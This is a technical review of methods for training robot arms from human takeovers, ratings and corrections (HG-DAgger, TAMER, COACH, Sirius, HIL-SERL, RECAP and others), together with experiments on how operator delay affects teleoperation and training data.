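Late takeovers leave another gap in the data. Intervention delay is the time between the policy's error and the operator's takeover. If the delay is 0.4 s, the arm carries out eight commands and moves 4 mm before the first correction. DAgger would have a label for each of those eight situations. HG-DAgger has examples of returning from 4 mm away but perhaps none of correcting a 1 mm error. Kelly and colleagues state that their method is unsuitable where a person can't recognise danger and react to it quickly.

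HG-DAgger also uses the moments of takeover to estimate which situations are safe. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the disagreement between their outputs serves as a measure of doubt. The algorithm records the doubt at each takeover and sets a threshold by averaging the last quarter of these values. In simulation, a car that started in situations above the threshold collided 12 times as often per metre as one that started below it. If drivers took over late, when the car was already in less familiar situations, the threshold would probably be too high and some dangerous situations would count as safe.

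### TAMER: predicting what a person will approve of

An operator who can't steer the arm through a tight insertion may still recognise a good one. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method that needs only such judgements. TAMER trains a model *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) that predicts how the person would rate action *a* in situation *s*, and the machine takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The model doesn't have to predict the exact ratings as long as it ranks the actions in the right order.

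TAMER's model, *Ĥ*, predicts only the immediate rating rather than the sum of future rewards that a critic estimates. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive person has already considered what an action will lead to, so the rating is a direct label for recent behaviour. When no rating comes, TAMER leaves the model unchanged because the person may not be watching.

A controller that treats ratings as ordinary rewards and maximises their sum over time can learn to avoid finishing its task. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the "positive circuits" problem and trace it to people's tendency to give more praise than blame. Suppose an operator praises a robot arm each time it brings a part towards a hole, and a successful insertion ends the attempt. The arm would collect more total praise by repeating the approach than by inserting the part.

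### Which moment a rating refers to

With several steps per second, nobody can rate one step before the next begins. TAMER therefore divides each rating among the recent steps. Suppose a rating arrives at time *t*, and step *i* ran from *a*ᵢ to *b*ᵢ. If *f*(*x*) is the probability density of a reaction delay of *x* seconds, the step's share of the rating is

*w*ᵢ = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*, from *x* = *t* − *b*ᵢ to *x* = *t* − *a*ᵢ.

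In words, the share is the probability that the person was reacting to something that happened during that step.

Suppose the arm takes steps of 0.1 s and the operator's delay is equally likely to have any value from 0.2 to 0.8 s. These delays are only illustrative, since real ones have to be measured in experiments. The delay's probability density is 1/0.6 per second within that range and zero outside it. If the operator presses "bad" at 2.0 s, the cause lies between 1.2 and 1.8 s. Six steps fall in that window, and each receives 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, of the rating. If the press comes at 2.05 s instead, the window covers five whole steps and half a step at each end. The whole steps still receive one sixth each, and the two half-covered steps receive one twelfth each.

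In one common form of training, the predicted rating of each step moves towards the rating that the person gave, weighted by the step's share. If the only real mistake was a hard push at 1.5 s, the push receives one sixth of the blame and five harmless steps receive the rest. Many ratings together can correct this error, because the push appears in every bad window while the steps around it vary. But if the arm always slows down just before it pushes, the error remains, because the data can't show which of the two the operator dislikes.

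Ignoring the delay gives the whole rating to the step that has just ended, from 1.9 to 2.0 s. Under the assumed delays, the operator can't have been reacting to that step. By then the arm may have started to back away from the board, so the rating meant for the hard push would teach it not to back away.

A wrong estimate of the delay can do similar harm. If a tired operator's delays range from 0.6 to 1.2 s, only a third of the ratings refer to behaviour inside the assumed window, and the rest give no credit or blame to the behaviour that prompted them.

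*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) was an early test of what happens when training ignores delays in feedback. The researchers trained software to find its way through a small maze. A program stood in for the human observer and rated each move as good if it brought the software closer to the goal and bad otherwise. Ratings arrived zero, one or two steps late, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively.

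DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned better when the researchers simply added ratings that arrived promptly to its reward. With delayed ratings, it performed about the same as without any ratings. Arakawa and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that ratings can have a negative effect if the software ignores the delay, but this comparison did not show one.

DQN-TAMER, the researchers' own method, trains a critic on the task's rewards and a separate model on the ratings. It chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the two predictions and gradually lowers the weight of the ratings. It learned well even though it assumed all three delays were equally likely. It also kept improving after the observer stopped giving ratings, while a version of TAMER that learned only from ratings stagnated. However, a two-step delay in a static maze is a mild test, because a robot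 arm can pass through many different situations in the time a person takes to react.

### COACH: ratings relative to current behaviour

People may rate an action by comparing it with what the machine usually does. COACH, an algorithm from 2017, builds on this idea by treating a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage,

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*),

where *Q* is the expected future reward after the action and *V* is the average of *Q* over the actions that the current policy would choose. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, explain the consequence: praise for the best action fades to zero as the machine becomes certain to choose it.

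Suppose a careful insertion is worth 0.9 and a hasty one 0.5. If the policy chooses each half the time, its average is 0.7, and the ratings should be +0.2 and −0.2. Once it chooses the careful insertion 95% of the time, the average rises to 0.88, and the ratings should be only +0.02 for a careful insertion and −0.38 for a hasty one. If an algorithm treated these ratings as rewards, its reward for careful work would fall by nine tenths, although the operator's opinion of that work hadn't changed.

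How well an algorithm learns therefore depends on what the operator means by a rating. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, compared three possible meanings. The rating can be the immediate reward for an action, a yes-or-no label for whether the action was the intended one, or an advantage. They also changed COACH slightly and called the result E-COACH. After each action it makes two updates:

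*e* ← *e* + ∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*)

*θ* ← *θ* + *α γ*ᵗ *f e*

Here *θ* stands for the policy's parameters, *f* for the rating, *α* for the size of the adjustment and *γ*ᵗ for the discount after *t* steps. The eligibility trace *e* adds up the parameter changes that would make each action taken so far more likely. A positive rating therefore makes those actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The original COACH omits *γ*ᵗ and can gradually reduce the weight of older actions in the trace.

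| Meaning of the rating | COACH | E-COACH | TAMER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate reward | Can settle on a worse policy | Converges | Fails |
| Intended action, yes or no | Can settle on a worse policy | Converges | Works if it tries enough actions |
| Advantage | Should converge | Converges | Unproven |

COACH omits the discount factor *γ*, so it can choose the wrong action. In Shah and colleagues' example, going left brings a reward of 4 and then 10, while going right brings 10 immediately. Left is better only if *γ* is above 0.6. At *γ* = 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH goes left because it behaves as if *γ* were 1.

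TAMER fails when an operator rates only immediate progress, because it does not account for what happens after the current action. If a cable jams, for example, the arm has to back away before it can try again. The operator will mark the retreat as bad, and TAMER will learn to keep pushing.

Convergence is also a weaker guarantee than it may appear. For immediate rewards and advantages, the proof shows that E-COACH's average update points towards a higher expected reward, so learning can end at a policy that is better only than its close neighbours. The result for yes-or-no labels assumes that learning gets close to an optimal policy. All three proofs assume that the person's feedback keeps one meaning and that the person rates each action before the next, but no operator can rate 20 commands per second.

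The discount also has a practical drawback. With *γ* = 0.97, a rating at step 100 changes the policy only about 5% as much as the same rating at the start, yet the last steps of an insertion often matter most.

Shah and colleagues cite behavioural evidence that people don't usually base their ratings on immediate reward. A factory can reduce uncertainty about what ratings mean by telling operators what the buttons mean and choosing an algorithm that interprets them the same way. For TAMER, asking operators "Was that the right move?" is safer than asking "Did that move help just now?"

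### Takeovers as judgements

A takeover provides the operator's commands as training data and suggests that the operator disliked what the controller did just before. HG-DAgger uses only the commands. Expert Intervention Learning (Spencer et al.) also uses the timing, treating uninterrupted running as acceptable and the last moments before a takeover as bad.

The method trains a score *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each situation, where a higher score is worse. Despite the letter, this is not a critic, because it doesn't estimate future reward. The machine chooses the action with the lowest score, and training applies three penalties:

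- For acceptable behaviour, the penalty is max(0, *Q* − *B*), which pushes the score below a threshold *B*.
- For bad behaviour, it is max(0, *B* − *Q*), which pushes the score above the threshold.
- During a takeover, there is a penalty whenever the operator's action scores worse than an alternative.

Under the method's assumptions, a policy can learn even from a stop button. Spencer and colleagues prove that the first two penalties are enough to find a policy that stays within acceptable behaviour nearly as well as any scoring rule of the same type.

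The proof assumes that the operator never intervenes while the behaviour is acceptable and takes over as soon as it becomes unacceptable. In tests with a small robot car, the researchers marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. They chose 15 based on how far ahead the car planned its path, which was usually much longer than the driver's reaction time.

Suppose the cable arm uses the same rule at 20 commands per second, and the operator takes over at 3.0 s. Everything from 2.25 s onwards counts as bad. If the error began at 2.6 s, the label covers all of it, along with 0.35 s of harmless movement. If the operator was distracted and the error began at 1.5 s, the first 0.75 s of the error goes into the data as acceptable. If the operator misses the error altogether, the whole error goes into the data as acceptable.

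The extra information made the car drive more smoothly with Expert Intervention Learning than with HG-DAgger. The researchers' measure of jerkiness was 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning, 0.0217 for HG-DAgger and 0.0114 for the human driver. HG-DAgger's policy weaved from side to side because its data consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries. However, HG-DAgger needed fewer of the driver's commands to learn a turn without collisions, 223 compared with 311.

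Consistent judgement was essential. In a simulated racing game, the researchers replaced the driver with a program that scored similar-looking situations very differently. Both methods learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. In another simulation, they varied how readily the expert intervened. An expert who intervened too soon kept the car from reaching the situations it needed to learn about, and one who waited too long gave it hardly any corrections.

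Sirius, from Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, treats the period before a takeover more cautiously. It sorts the data into demonstrations, ordinary robot actions, takeovers and the actions just before takeovers. It then trains by behaviour cloning, with a weight for each group:

weight = desired share of the training data / actual share.

The desired share is one half for takeovers and zero for the actions just before them. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot actions fill the rest. Each weight is the desired share divided by the actual share. If the recordings consist of 20% demonstrations, 65% ordinary robot actions, 10% takeovers and 5% actions just before takeovers, the weights are 1, about 0.46, 5 and 0, respectively. One moment of takeover therefore counts about 11 times as much as one moment of ordinary robot action.

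Sirius counts the last 15 robot actions, or about two seconds, as the period before a takeover. Liu and colleagues chose that length because their operator took about two seconds on average to react to undesired behaviour. The method therefore assumes one fixed delay fits every takeover. If an operator takes three seconds to react, the first second of the error remains among the ordinary robot actions, and the policy learns to copy it.

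A takeover unrelated to an error, such as one to finish a batch by hand, does less harm in Sirius than in Expert Intervention Learning. Sirius would lose only two seconds of useful data, whereas Expert Intervention Learning would label the good movements before the takeover as bad.

In two simulated assembly tasks, success fell when Liu and colleagues treated the actions before takeovers as ordinary robot data instead of discarding them. It also fell when they raised or lowered the takeovers' share from one half. Each task had only one operator, so the results can't show how well a two-second window suits other people. Systems such as Luo and colleagues' HIL-SERL and the later RECAP also train a critic on the outcome of each attempt, which gives them information that doesn't depend on when the operator reacted.

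Sirius and Expert Intervention Learning treat an operator's inaction as approval. That is reasonable only if the operator is watching and willing to step in. An operator who over-trusts the arm will let more errors pass, and training will then reinforce them.

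## Experiments on delay between operator and machine

In theory, a person who keeps making corrections based on an out-of-date picture will overshoot, but people can change how they work once they notice a delay. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) timed people using a remote arm to grasp a small block with delays of up to 3.2 s. Under certain conditions, the researchers could predict how long the task would take with a delay from measurements that didn't depend on the delay.

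### Moving and waiting

The prediction works because of how operators adapt. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most of them spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement without feedback, paused until they could see the result, and then made the next one. Completion time with delay is then roughly

time without delay + number of waits × delay.

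A task that takes 10 s without delay and needs four waits would take about 24 s with a delay of 3.5 s. Waiting also prevents the growing swings seen in the control loop in the worked example, because the operator never corrects an error that an earlier command has already removed.

*Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) tested the strategy on a more flexible arm. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 s by running one video tape through two recorders. Three students stacked blocks, put a peg in a hole and placed a plate over a peg. They didn't know the earlier studies and nobody suggested a strategy, but all three moved and waited. Their first movements were too large in every direction, and the overshoot shrank with practice. Delay increased the share of time they spent on final positioning, the most precise part of each task. Holding still was hard,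 since even breathing could move the control enough to spoil an alignment.

One early remedy for delay was to automate the steps that required precision. In McCandlish (1967), *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, operators of a simulated arm could call up automatic routines that gripped a block, found the target hole and lowered the block into it. The routines reduced the operators' effort more than the time they took. McCandlish also had anecdotal evidence that operators wanted to watch the routines run, to stay confident that the arm was doing what they intended.

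Move-and-wait works only if the machine and the workpiece stay still during the wait. The machine doesn't stay still if a learned policy keeps moving the arm after the operator stops correcting it.

### Where the delay comes from

Delays within a building are much shorter than Black's 3.5 s, and the network may account for very little of what remains. *ExtremControl* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that copies an operator's movements about 54 ms later. The robot's joints take 46 ms of that to catch up with their targets. Motion capture adds about 4 ms, and transmission and computing together add less than 2 ms.

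The joints lag because a controller that receives only target positions always trails a moving target. For slow movements, the lag is about

2(1 − *η*)/*ω*,

where *ω* is the joint's natural frequency and *η* is the share of the target's speed that the controller also receives. With *ω* at 10 radians per second, the formula gives 0.2 s for positions alone and 0.02 s when the controller receives 90% of the speed as well. The saving in the complete system was smaller, about 70 ms.

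The researchers also estimated the delay of ten other humanoid systems by comparing the person's and robot's movements in published videos. The estimates ranged from about 180 ms to more than 700 ms. When they checked the method on their own robot, two camera views gave 55 and 60 ms, compared with 51 ms from motion capture.

These figures cover only the path from the operator's movement to the robot's. An operator who watches through a camera also waits for the picture. Kosanovic, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2025), in *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning*, report a delay of about 100 ms in the video link of a small humanoid. The robot's neck also takes about 100 ms to follow the operator's head.

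Software can delay a robot's motion by much longer than its computing time. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) found in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* that some filters for smoothing movements run in less than 0.01 ms but make the motion lag by more than 200 ms at certain frequencies. Engineers therefore need to time the whole path from the operator's command to the picture of the robot's response.

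### Delays of a fraction of a second

*ExtremControl* tested how such delays affect performance by holding the operator's movements in a queue before passing them to the robot's policy. It ran ten trials of each task at each delay.

| Approximate total delay | Ping-pong balls returned | Time balancing a ball on a paddle | Time to stack cubes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
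| 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 s | 9.5 s |
| 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |

The fall in returns from eight in ten to two in ten is unlikely to be chance, but the step from eight to six easily could be. Balancing time halved as the delay rose from 50 to 100 ms, which is still well below a person's reaction time. A ball on a paddle starts to roll away, so the operator has to correct quickly, which leaves little margin for delay. Stacking doesn't need such quick corrections because the cubes stay where they are. Average stacking time rose at every step, but individual times varied so much that ten trials are weak evidence for the size of the slowdown. The researchers don't state how many people operated the robot in this test, so the results may reflect the skill of a single operator.

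An operator driving a robot along a route can also cope with delay by slowing down. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, had ten people steer a simulated mobile robot with a joystick. They delayed the commands by 0 to 500 ms in steps of 100 ms and told participants to finish as quickly and accurately as possible. As the delay grew, people drove more slowly but still strayed farther from the route. Both speed and accuracy first worsened significantly between 200 and 300 ms. Electrical recordings from the scalp indicated greater mental effort at a shorter delay, between 100 and 200 ms.

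With ten participants, the experiment could miss small losses between neighbouring delays, so performance may have begun to decline before the "first significant" loss. Chen and colleagues suggest 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay, partly because they found no significant change in speed or brain activity between 400 and 500 ms. That is a poor reason to permit 400 ms, since driving had already become slower and less accurate by 300 ms, and such a small sample can't establish that the decline had stopped.

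### Pauses and detours in the training data

When an operator's movements are used as training data, a delay during the session can affect the robot long afterwards. The Maniformer team, which draws on more than 200,000 hours of robot data, ran a small test of delay. Operators moved a simulated gripper to targets 2, 4 or 8 cm in size, with ten trials per condition. For the smallest target, the average time rose from about 13 s with no added delay to 26 s with 200 ms and 62 s with 800 ms. Each extra 100 ms added roughly 6 s over the whole range, which fits Ferrell's rule that time grows in proportion to delay. The team found little further improvement when the total delay fell below about 100 ms.

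Operators overshot the target, waited for the delayed video to catch up and then reversed. A recording of such an attempt still counts as a success, and behaviour cloning trains the robot to copy every movement in it, including the overshoot.

In a separate test of flawed recordings, the team trained four policies to move two blocks, using 100 demonstrations for each policy. They replaced 0, 20, 50 or 80% of the demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours and had wrist paths about 33% longer on average. Between the cleanest and the most contaminated sets, the average path in the demonstrations grew by 0.215 m and the trained robot's path grew by 0.194 m, so about 90% of the added distance carried over to the robot.

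The policy smoothed out more than half of the added jerkiness. Changes of speed and reversals of direction became more frequent, while short slowdowns showed no steady trend, so the policy didn't simply reproduce the pauses. The mismatch in velocity between successive action chunks also rose, from 36% to 78% of the velocity before the switch. The robot trained on the most contaminated data took 32.6 s to finish, compared with 25.3 s for the one trained on clean data.

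In this second test, the team varied the share of flawed demonstrations, not the delay. It is reasonable to infer that delay can lead a robot to learn detours, but the team did not test the whole sequence from delay to learned detours in one experiment, and some of its results come from a single training run. If the inference is right, systems that give takeovers extra weight in training would also magnify the overshoots that delay causes operators to make.

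### Slower work before failed work

Success rates can stay high while cooperation between person and machine gets worse. In *CARE*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that carries a load while following a person. Their simulated operator walked, slowed, waited or resumed depending on the robot's progress, and they delayed these responses by 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 s. On the test routes, the operator could walk straight ahead, but the robot had to go around an obstacle.

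Longer delays had less effect on the share of runs that reached the end than on the share in which the robot lost track of the operator or stalled. This is partly a matter of definition, because a run with a stall can still count as a success. A log of completed jobs would therefore not include the stalls. The experiment did not test how real people behave when their own responses are late, because the researchers programmed the operator's behaviour.

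Delayed and missing commands also have different effects. In simulated remote control, *TEAR* (2026) found that added delay mainly made successful trials longer. Losing a moderate share of data packets had little effect on success, but severe losses reduced it because the robot could be left acting on old or incomplete commands. Engineers therefore need to know how often commands fail to arrive as well as how long they are delayed.

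### No single threshold

These results don't support one delay limit for all tasks. Ball balancing got worse at delays between 50 and 100 ms, but the Maniformer team saw little effect in that range on reaching a stationary target. The drivers' performance first got detectably worse between 200 and 300 ms, and Black's students could still put a peg in a hole at 3.5 s. The tolerable delay depends on how quickly the situation changes without the operator, how precise the movement has to be and whether the task allows the operator to wait.

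Surgeons who operate through a remote robot can reduce the effect of delay by scaling down their movements, so that a large hand movement produces a small movement of the instrument. This is similar to lowering the correction strength *k* in the worked loop. Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* that the best scaling at a given delay differed from user to user. A factory could let each operator adjust the sensitivity of the SpaceMouse, though a setting that suits one delay may be wrong if the link slows down.

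A delay that barely affects cube stacking still matters for an emergency stop, because it increases the distance a person must keep from the robot.

For corrections, it is sensible to add delay deliberately at the actual station and measure errors, overshoots and stalls as well as completion time. Maniformer recommends 100 ms, which is a reasonable starting target for handling stationary objects but too long to assume safe for a part that slips, swings or rolls.

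### From continuous control to occasional takeover

The people in these experiments controlled the machine throughout each trial, whereas the supervisor of a learned controller may take over for a few seconds after a long period of watching. A supervisor who rarely takes over would probably have less practice with the delay. Black's students trained for four and a half hours before he recorded any results, and when equipment failures interrupted the tests, he gave them another practice session to regain their skill. However, a short takeover may need only one or two movements, which limits the time spent waiting. These experiments also leave out the time a supervisor needs to notice an error, which can be much longer for someone who is distracted.

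Few of the tasks resemble factory work. Black's peg task is among the closest, but even his smaller hole was 3.2 mm wider than the peg, while the cables in Pohang have a clearance of 0.3 to 0.6 mm. Since delay affected precise positioning most in his tests, it would probably slow an operator in Pohang more than it slowed his participants.

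## Robot trials in which people correct the policy

An operator who learns to work around a delay can finish the current task, but the robot's next attempt will be no better unless the corrections also improve the policy. Much of the recent work on learning from corrections starts from HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning), a system that Luo and colleagues published in 2024. Other groups have since extended it, automated parts of it and rerun it for comparison, with very different results.

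### How HIL-SERL trains a policy

Two programs run side by side. The actor runs the current policy on the robot and passes on a record of every step. The learner uses these records to update the critic and the policy, and regularly sends the new policy back to the actor. Training for a new task goes as follows:

1. A person drives the arm through about ten attempts, which takes around five minutes, to collect images for the success classifier that later supplies the reward.
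2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a store called the demonstration buffer.
3. The policy begins to control the arm. Its steps go into a separate store, the reinforcement learning (RL) buffer.
4. When the arm gets stuck or heads for trouble, the operator takes over with the SpaceMouse. The operator's steps go into both buffers.
5. The learner draws half of every training batch from each buffer.

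Steps 3 to 5 run at the same time until the policy stops improving.

Each record contains a situation *s*, an action *a*, the reward *r* and the next situation *s*′. The learner moves the critic's estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

*r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *a*′ is the action that the current policy would choose next. The reward for a completed insertion first raises the value of the last movement, then of the movement before it, and so on back to the start. The learner also adjusts the policy towards actions with higher values, so the policy can end up taking a more direct route than the operator did.

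The policy for inserting a memory card learned from about 32,000 steps, or 53 minutes of movement, during a 90-minute session. Resets, pauses and computing took up the remaining time.

### HIL-SERL's results

Luo and colleagues trained policies for 12 tasks and tested each one 100 times without human help, and every attempt succeeded. Most tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours to train, but fitting a timing belt onto its pulleys took six hours. The researchers also ran three of the policies in sequence to build a complete shelf. This succeeded in all ten attempts, with up to two tries allowed for each part.

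| Task | Training time | HIL-SERL success | Comparison policy's success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory card | 1.5 h | 100% | 29% |
| USB plug, grasp and insert | 2.5 h | 100% | 26% |
| Cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 100% | 95% |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 h | 100% | 41% |
| Timing belt, two arms | 6 h | 100% | 2% |

Across the 12 tasks, the comparison policies averaged a 49.7% success rate and 9.6 s per attempt, against 5.4 s for HIL-SERL. Luo and colleagues label the comparison "BC", for behaviour cloning, but for ten of the tasks they used HG-DAgger, which, like HIL-SERL, learns from human takeovers. They gave HG-DAgger the same number of attempts as HIL-SERL and aimed for a similar number of takeovers. Most of the gap therefore reflects how the two methods used human corrections.

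A further test on three tasks measured what the corrections contributed. Without any human data, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts, never assembled the dashboard, and flipped an object in a pan every time. The robot therefore needed corrections for tasks in which the arm has to keep adjusting while it touches something, but not for a quick, rehearsed motion. The policy that whips a block out of a tower also learned without takeovers, so its perfect score is not evidence that real-time correction helps.

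### Why long takeovers inflate the critic

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success. Such takeovers cause the critic to overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable.

A likely mechanism is that the critic credits the policy with the operator's skill. Suppose the cable is stuck against the rim of its hole, where the policy nearly always fails, and the operator takes over and inserts it in three seconds. At ten steps per second and with *γ* = 0.97, success three seconds away is worth about 0.4, so the critic learns that value for the operator's first movement. It has no data on what happens when the policy acts from the same position. Because neural networks tend to give similar inputs similar outputs, the critic may also put the policy's own movement near 0.4, although its true value is close to zero.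 The update rule then passes this overestimate back to the movement that got the cable stuck, so training does little to discourage the policy from getting stuck.

The operator frees the cable with a short correction and hands back control. The policy then succeeds or fails by itself, which gives the critic the data it lacked. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

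This advice comes from experience, not a controlled comparison. The researchers themselves used long takeovers at the start of training, when the policy could do little alone, and shortened them as it improved. An operator on a production line would have a reason to keep takeovers long, because finishing the part by hand is often the surest way to save it.

### RECAP: labelling actions as better or worse than expected

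RECAP applies corrections to much larger policies. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used it to train a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that takes in images and a written instruction and outputs movements. RECAP learns in batches. The robot makes several hundred attempts, some with human takeovers, and engineers then retrain the model.

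People first label each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step costs 1, and a failure adds a large penalty at the end. The critic learns to predict the total, so for an attempt that is going well its estimate *V* is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. The advantage of the robot's actions over *N* steps is then

*A* = (rewards over the *N* steps) + *V*(afterwards) − *V*(before).

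Suppose the critic predicts that a box will take 200 more steps, and after 50 steps it predicts another 130. The advantage is −50 − 130 + 200 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the forecast. If a flap had sprung open and the new prediction were 190 steps, the advantage would be −40.

RECAP converts these numbers into positive or negative labels, using a threshold for each task. It then trains the policy to reproduce all the recorded actions, with the label as an extra input. While the robot is running, the software sets this input to positive so that the policy produces the kind of action that did better than the forecast. Failed attempts stay in the data as examples of negative actions, whereas Gu and colleagues' system discards them.

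Actions from a takeover always get the positive label, whatever the critic estimates, so even clumsy corrections are labelled as good examples. Amin and colleagues justify this rule by assuming that experts always give good corrections, but they concede that taking over is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. They therefore rely on takeovers to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own attempts to refine details such as speed.

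The critic can also become somewhat too optimistic. If an operator rescues a box and the attempt counts as a success, the critic learns how long the job takes with human help. The error is probably smaller than in HIL-SERL, because the time spent on the rescue still counts against the mistake.

In the box task, the robot had 600 s to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a box, label it and place it in a crate. In each of two rounds, the team collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human takeovers. Boxes finished per hour fell after the first round and then rose to twice the starting level. The final policy succeeded at folding and at labelling about 90% of the time each. Stacking the finished box caused more of the remaining failures, and in most failures the robot ran out of time. A factory did real packaging with boxes that the robot made.

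Amin and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately, on laundry. Policies trained on the same data with two established ways of using the critic's estimates folded far fewer items per hour than the RECAP policy. When the robot practised on T-shirts and shorts without takeovers, its output rose by 50% over two rounds. It reached 97% success, again without takeovers, in a stricter test that required the shirt's collar to face up. These results show that labelled outcomes alone can improve a policy considerably. In the main experiments, Amin and colleagues didn't compare box policies trained with and without takeovers, so it isn't clear how much the 720 corrected attempts contributed.

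### SHaRe-RL: less to learn and a limit on force

*SHaRe-RL* (Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of learning to an industrial connector with a clearance of 0.2 to 0.4 mm, slightly tighter than the cable holes in Pohang. As in Pohang, fixed programs handle the predictable movements. The policy controls only the fine insertion, with two sideways movements and one rotation. During this phase the SpaceMouse can move the arm only in those three ways, so the operator can't demonstrate a movement the policy can't make.

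A separate layer of software limits the force in each direction. In free space the arm may command up to 30 N. Once the sensor in the wrist measures a contact force *F*, the limit falls to

*F*_lim = *F*_max [*α* + (1 − *α*) e^(−*F*/*θ*)],

where *α* sets the lowest possible limit and *θ* how quickly the limit falls. In a rigid contact where the arm pushes as hard as the limit allows, each new limit becomes the next measured force. With illustrative values of *α* = 0.15 and *θ* = 1.27 N, a force of 30 N is followed by 4.5, 5.2, 4.9 and 5.0 N. The force settles only if a small change in it changes the limit by less than that amount. Otherwise it would keep swinging, like the operator's loop with too much delay.

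In 20 trials, the researchers commanded a push of 20 N against a rigid stop. The force settled to within 1 N of the intended 5 N after an average of 0.3 s. The force can be higher before it settles, so the layer limits sustained pushing better than the first impact, and the test doesn't establish that the arm is safe to touch. Retraining the policy can't remove the layer, because the two are separate. The layer also helped the operator, who completed every demonstration, taking 4.5 s on average. With limits like those in HIL-SERL, the operator completed 90% of demonstrations and took 5.2 s on average.

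After three hours of training, SHaRe-RL inserted the connector in 20 of 20 attempts and took 3.5 s on average, a second less than the human expert. Without takeovers, it succeeded in 9 of 20. A version that imitated the operator's corrections instead of using reinforcement learning succeeded in 16 of 20. Chance could explain the gap between 16 and 20 but not the one between 9 and 20, although Stranghöner and colleagues trained each version only twice.

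### Automating the takeovers

According to *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), operators spend most of their effort during training on robots that are making no progress, rather than on robots in danger. The system tries to detect this lack of progress and help the robot without the operator. A network estimates how far the task has advanced, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system steps in roughly when the estimate has risen by an average of less than 0.005 per step over the last eight steps, weighted towards the most recent. It then searches a memory of earlier episodes for a similar situation and steers the arm towards a state from which the task went well. A person can still take over if this fails or the robot does something unsafe.

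Over five tasks, people controlled 14.6% of the training steps, 57% less than the 34.3% they controlled when the researchers used HIL-SERL alone. The average success rate was 88% instead of 81%, but with 100 test attempts per method, this difference could be due to chance. The 14.6% also excludes some earlier labour, because the system needs recorded successes and failures to train its estimate of progress, and past interventions to fill its memory.

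In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed rule with a scheduler that learns during training. It chooses among the policy, a movement back towards a demonstrated path, and a task program that combines standard movements with estimates of where the objects are. Each use of help carries a small penalty. The scheduler occasionally withholds help to test what the policy can do alone. In a ring-moving task, the policy's success rate rose from zero to 88% during training, and its share of control grew from 36% to 91%.

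People controlled only 0.77% of the steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL. The robot still had help on 56% of the steps, but nearly all of that help was automatic. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program and gave no human help, the final policies never succeeded on either of the two tasks tested. A factory that adopted this approach would save operators' time, but an engineer would first have to supply a program that can already do much of the job.

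### HIL-SERL in other laboratories

HIL-SERL's perfect scores come from its developers. The lowest come from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, a different group, at Tsinghua University.

| Who ran HIL-SERL | Tasks | Test attempts per task | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo and colleagues, its developers | 12 | 100 | 100% |
| Lin and colleagues | 5 | 60 | 84% |
| Deng and colleagues | 5 | 20 | 81% |
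| Stranghöner and colleagues | 1 | 20 | 65% |
| *ReF-HIL* | 5 | 60 | 5% |

Some of the gap comes from differences in how the task was defined. HIL-SERL's developers counted a memory card as inserted before it locked into place, which made it easier to pull out again. Deng and colleagues required it to lock, and HIL-SERL succeeded in 85% of attempts. In Stranghöner and colleagues' test, HIL-SERL had to control all six directions of movement without the fixed programs that SHaRe-RL used. The connector's starting angle also varied around all three axes, whereas HIL-SERL's developers varied the memory card's around only one.

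Training time differed too. HIL-SERL's developers continued each session until the policy stopped improving. Stranghöner and colleagues allowed three hours. Lin and colleagues gave all methods matched budgets, and their own system needed 29 to 131 minutes depending on the task. A fixed budget puts a method that learns slowly at a disadvantage, even if it would eventually do just as well.

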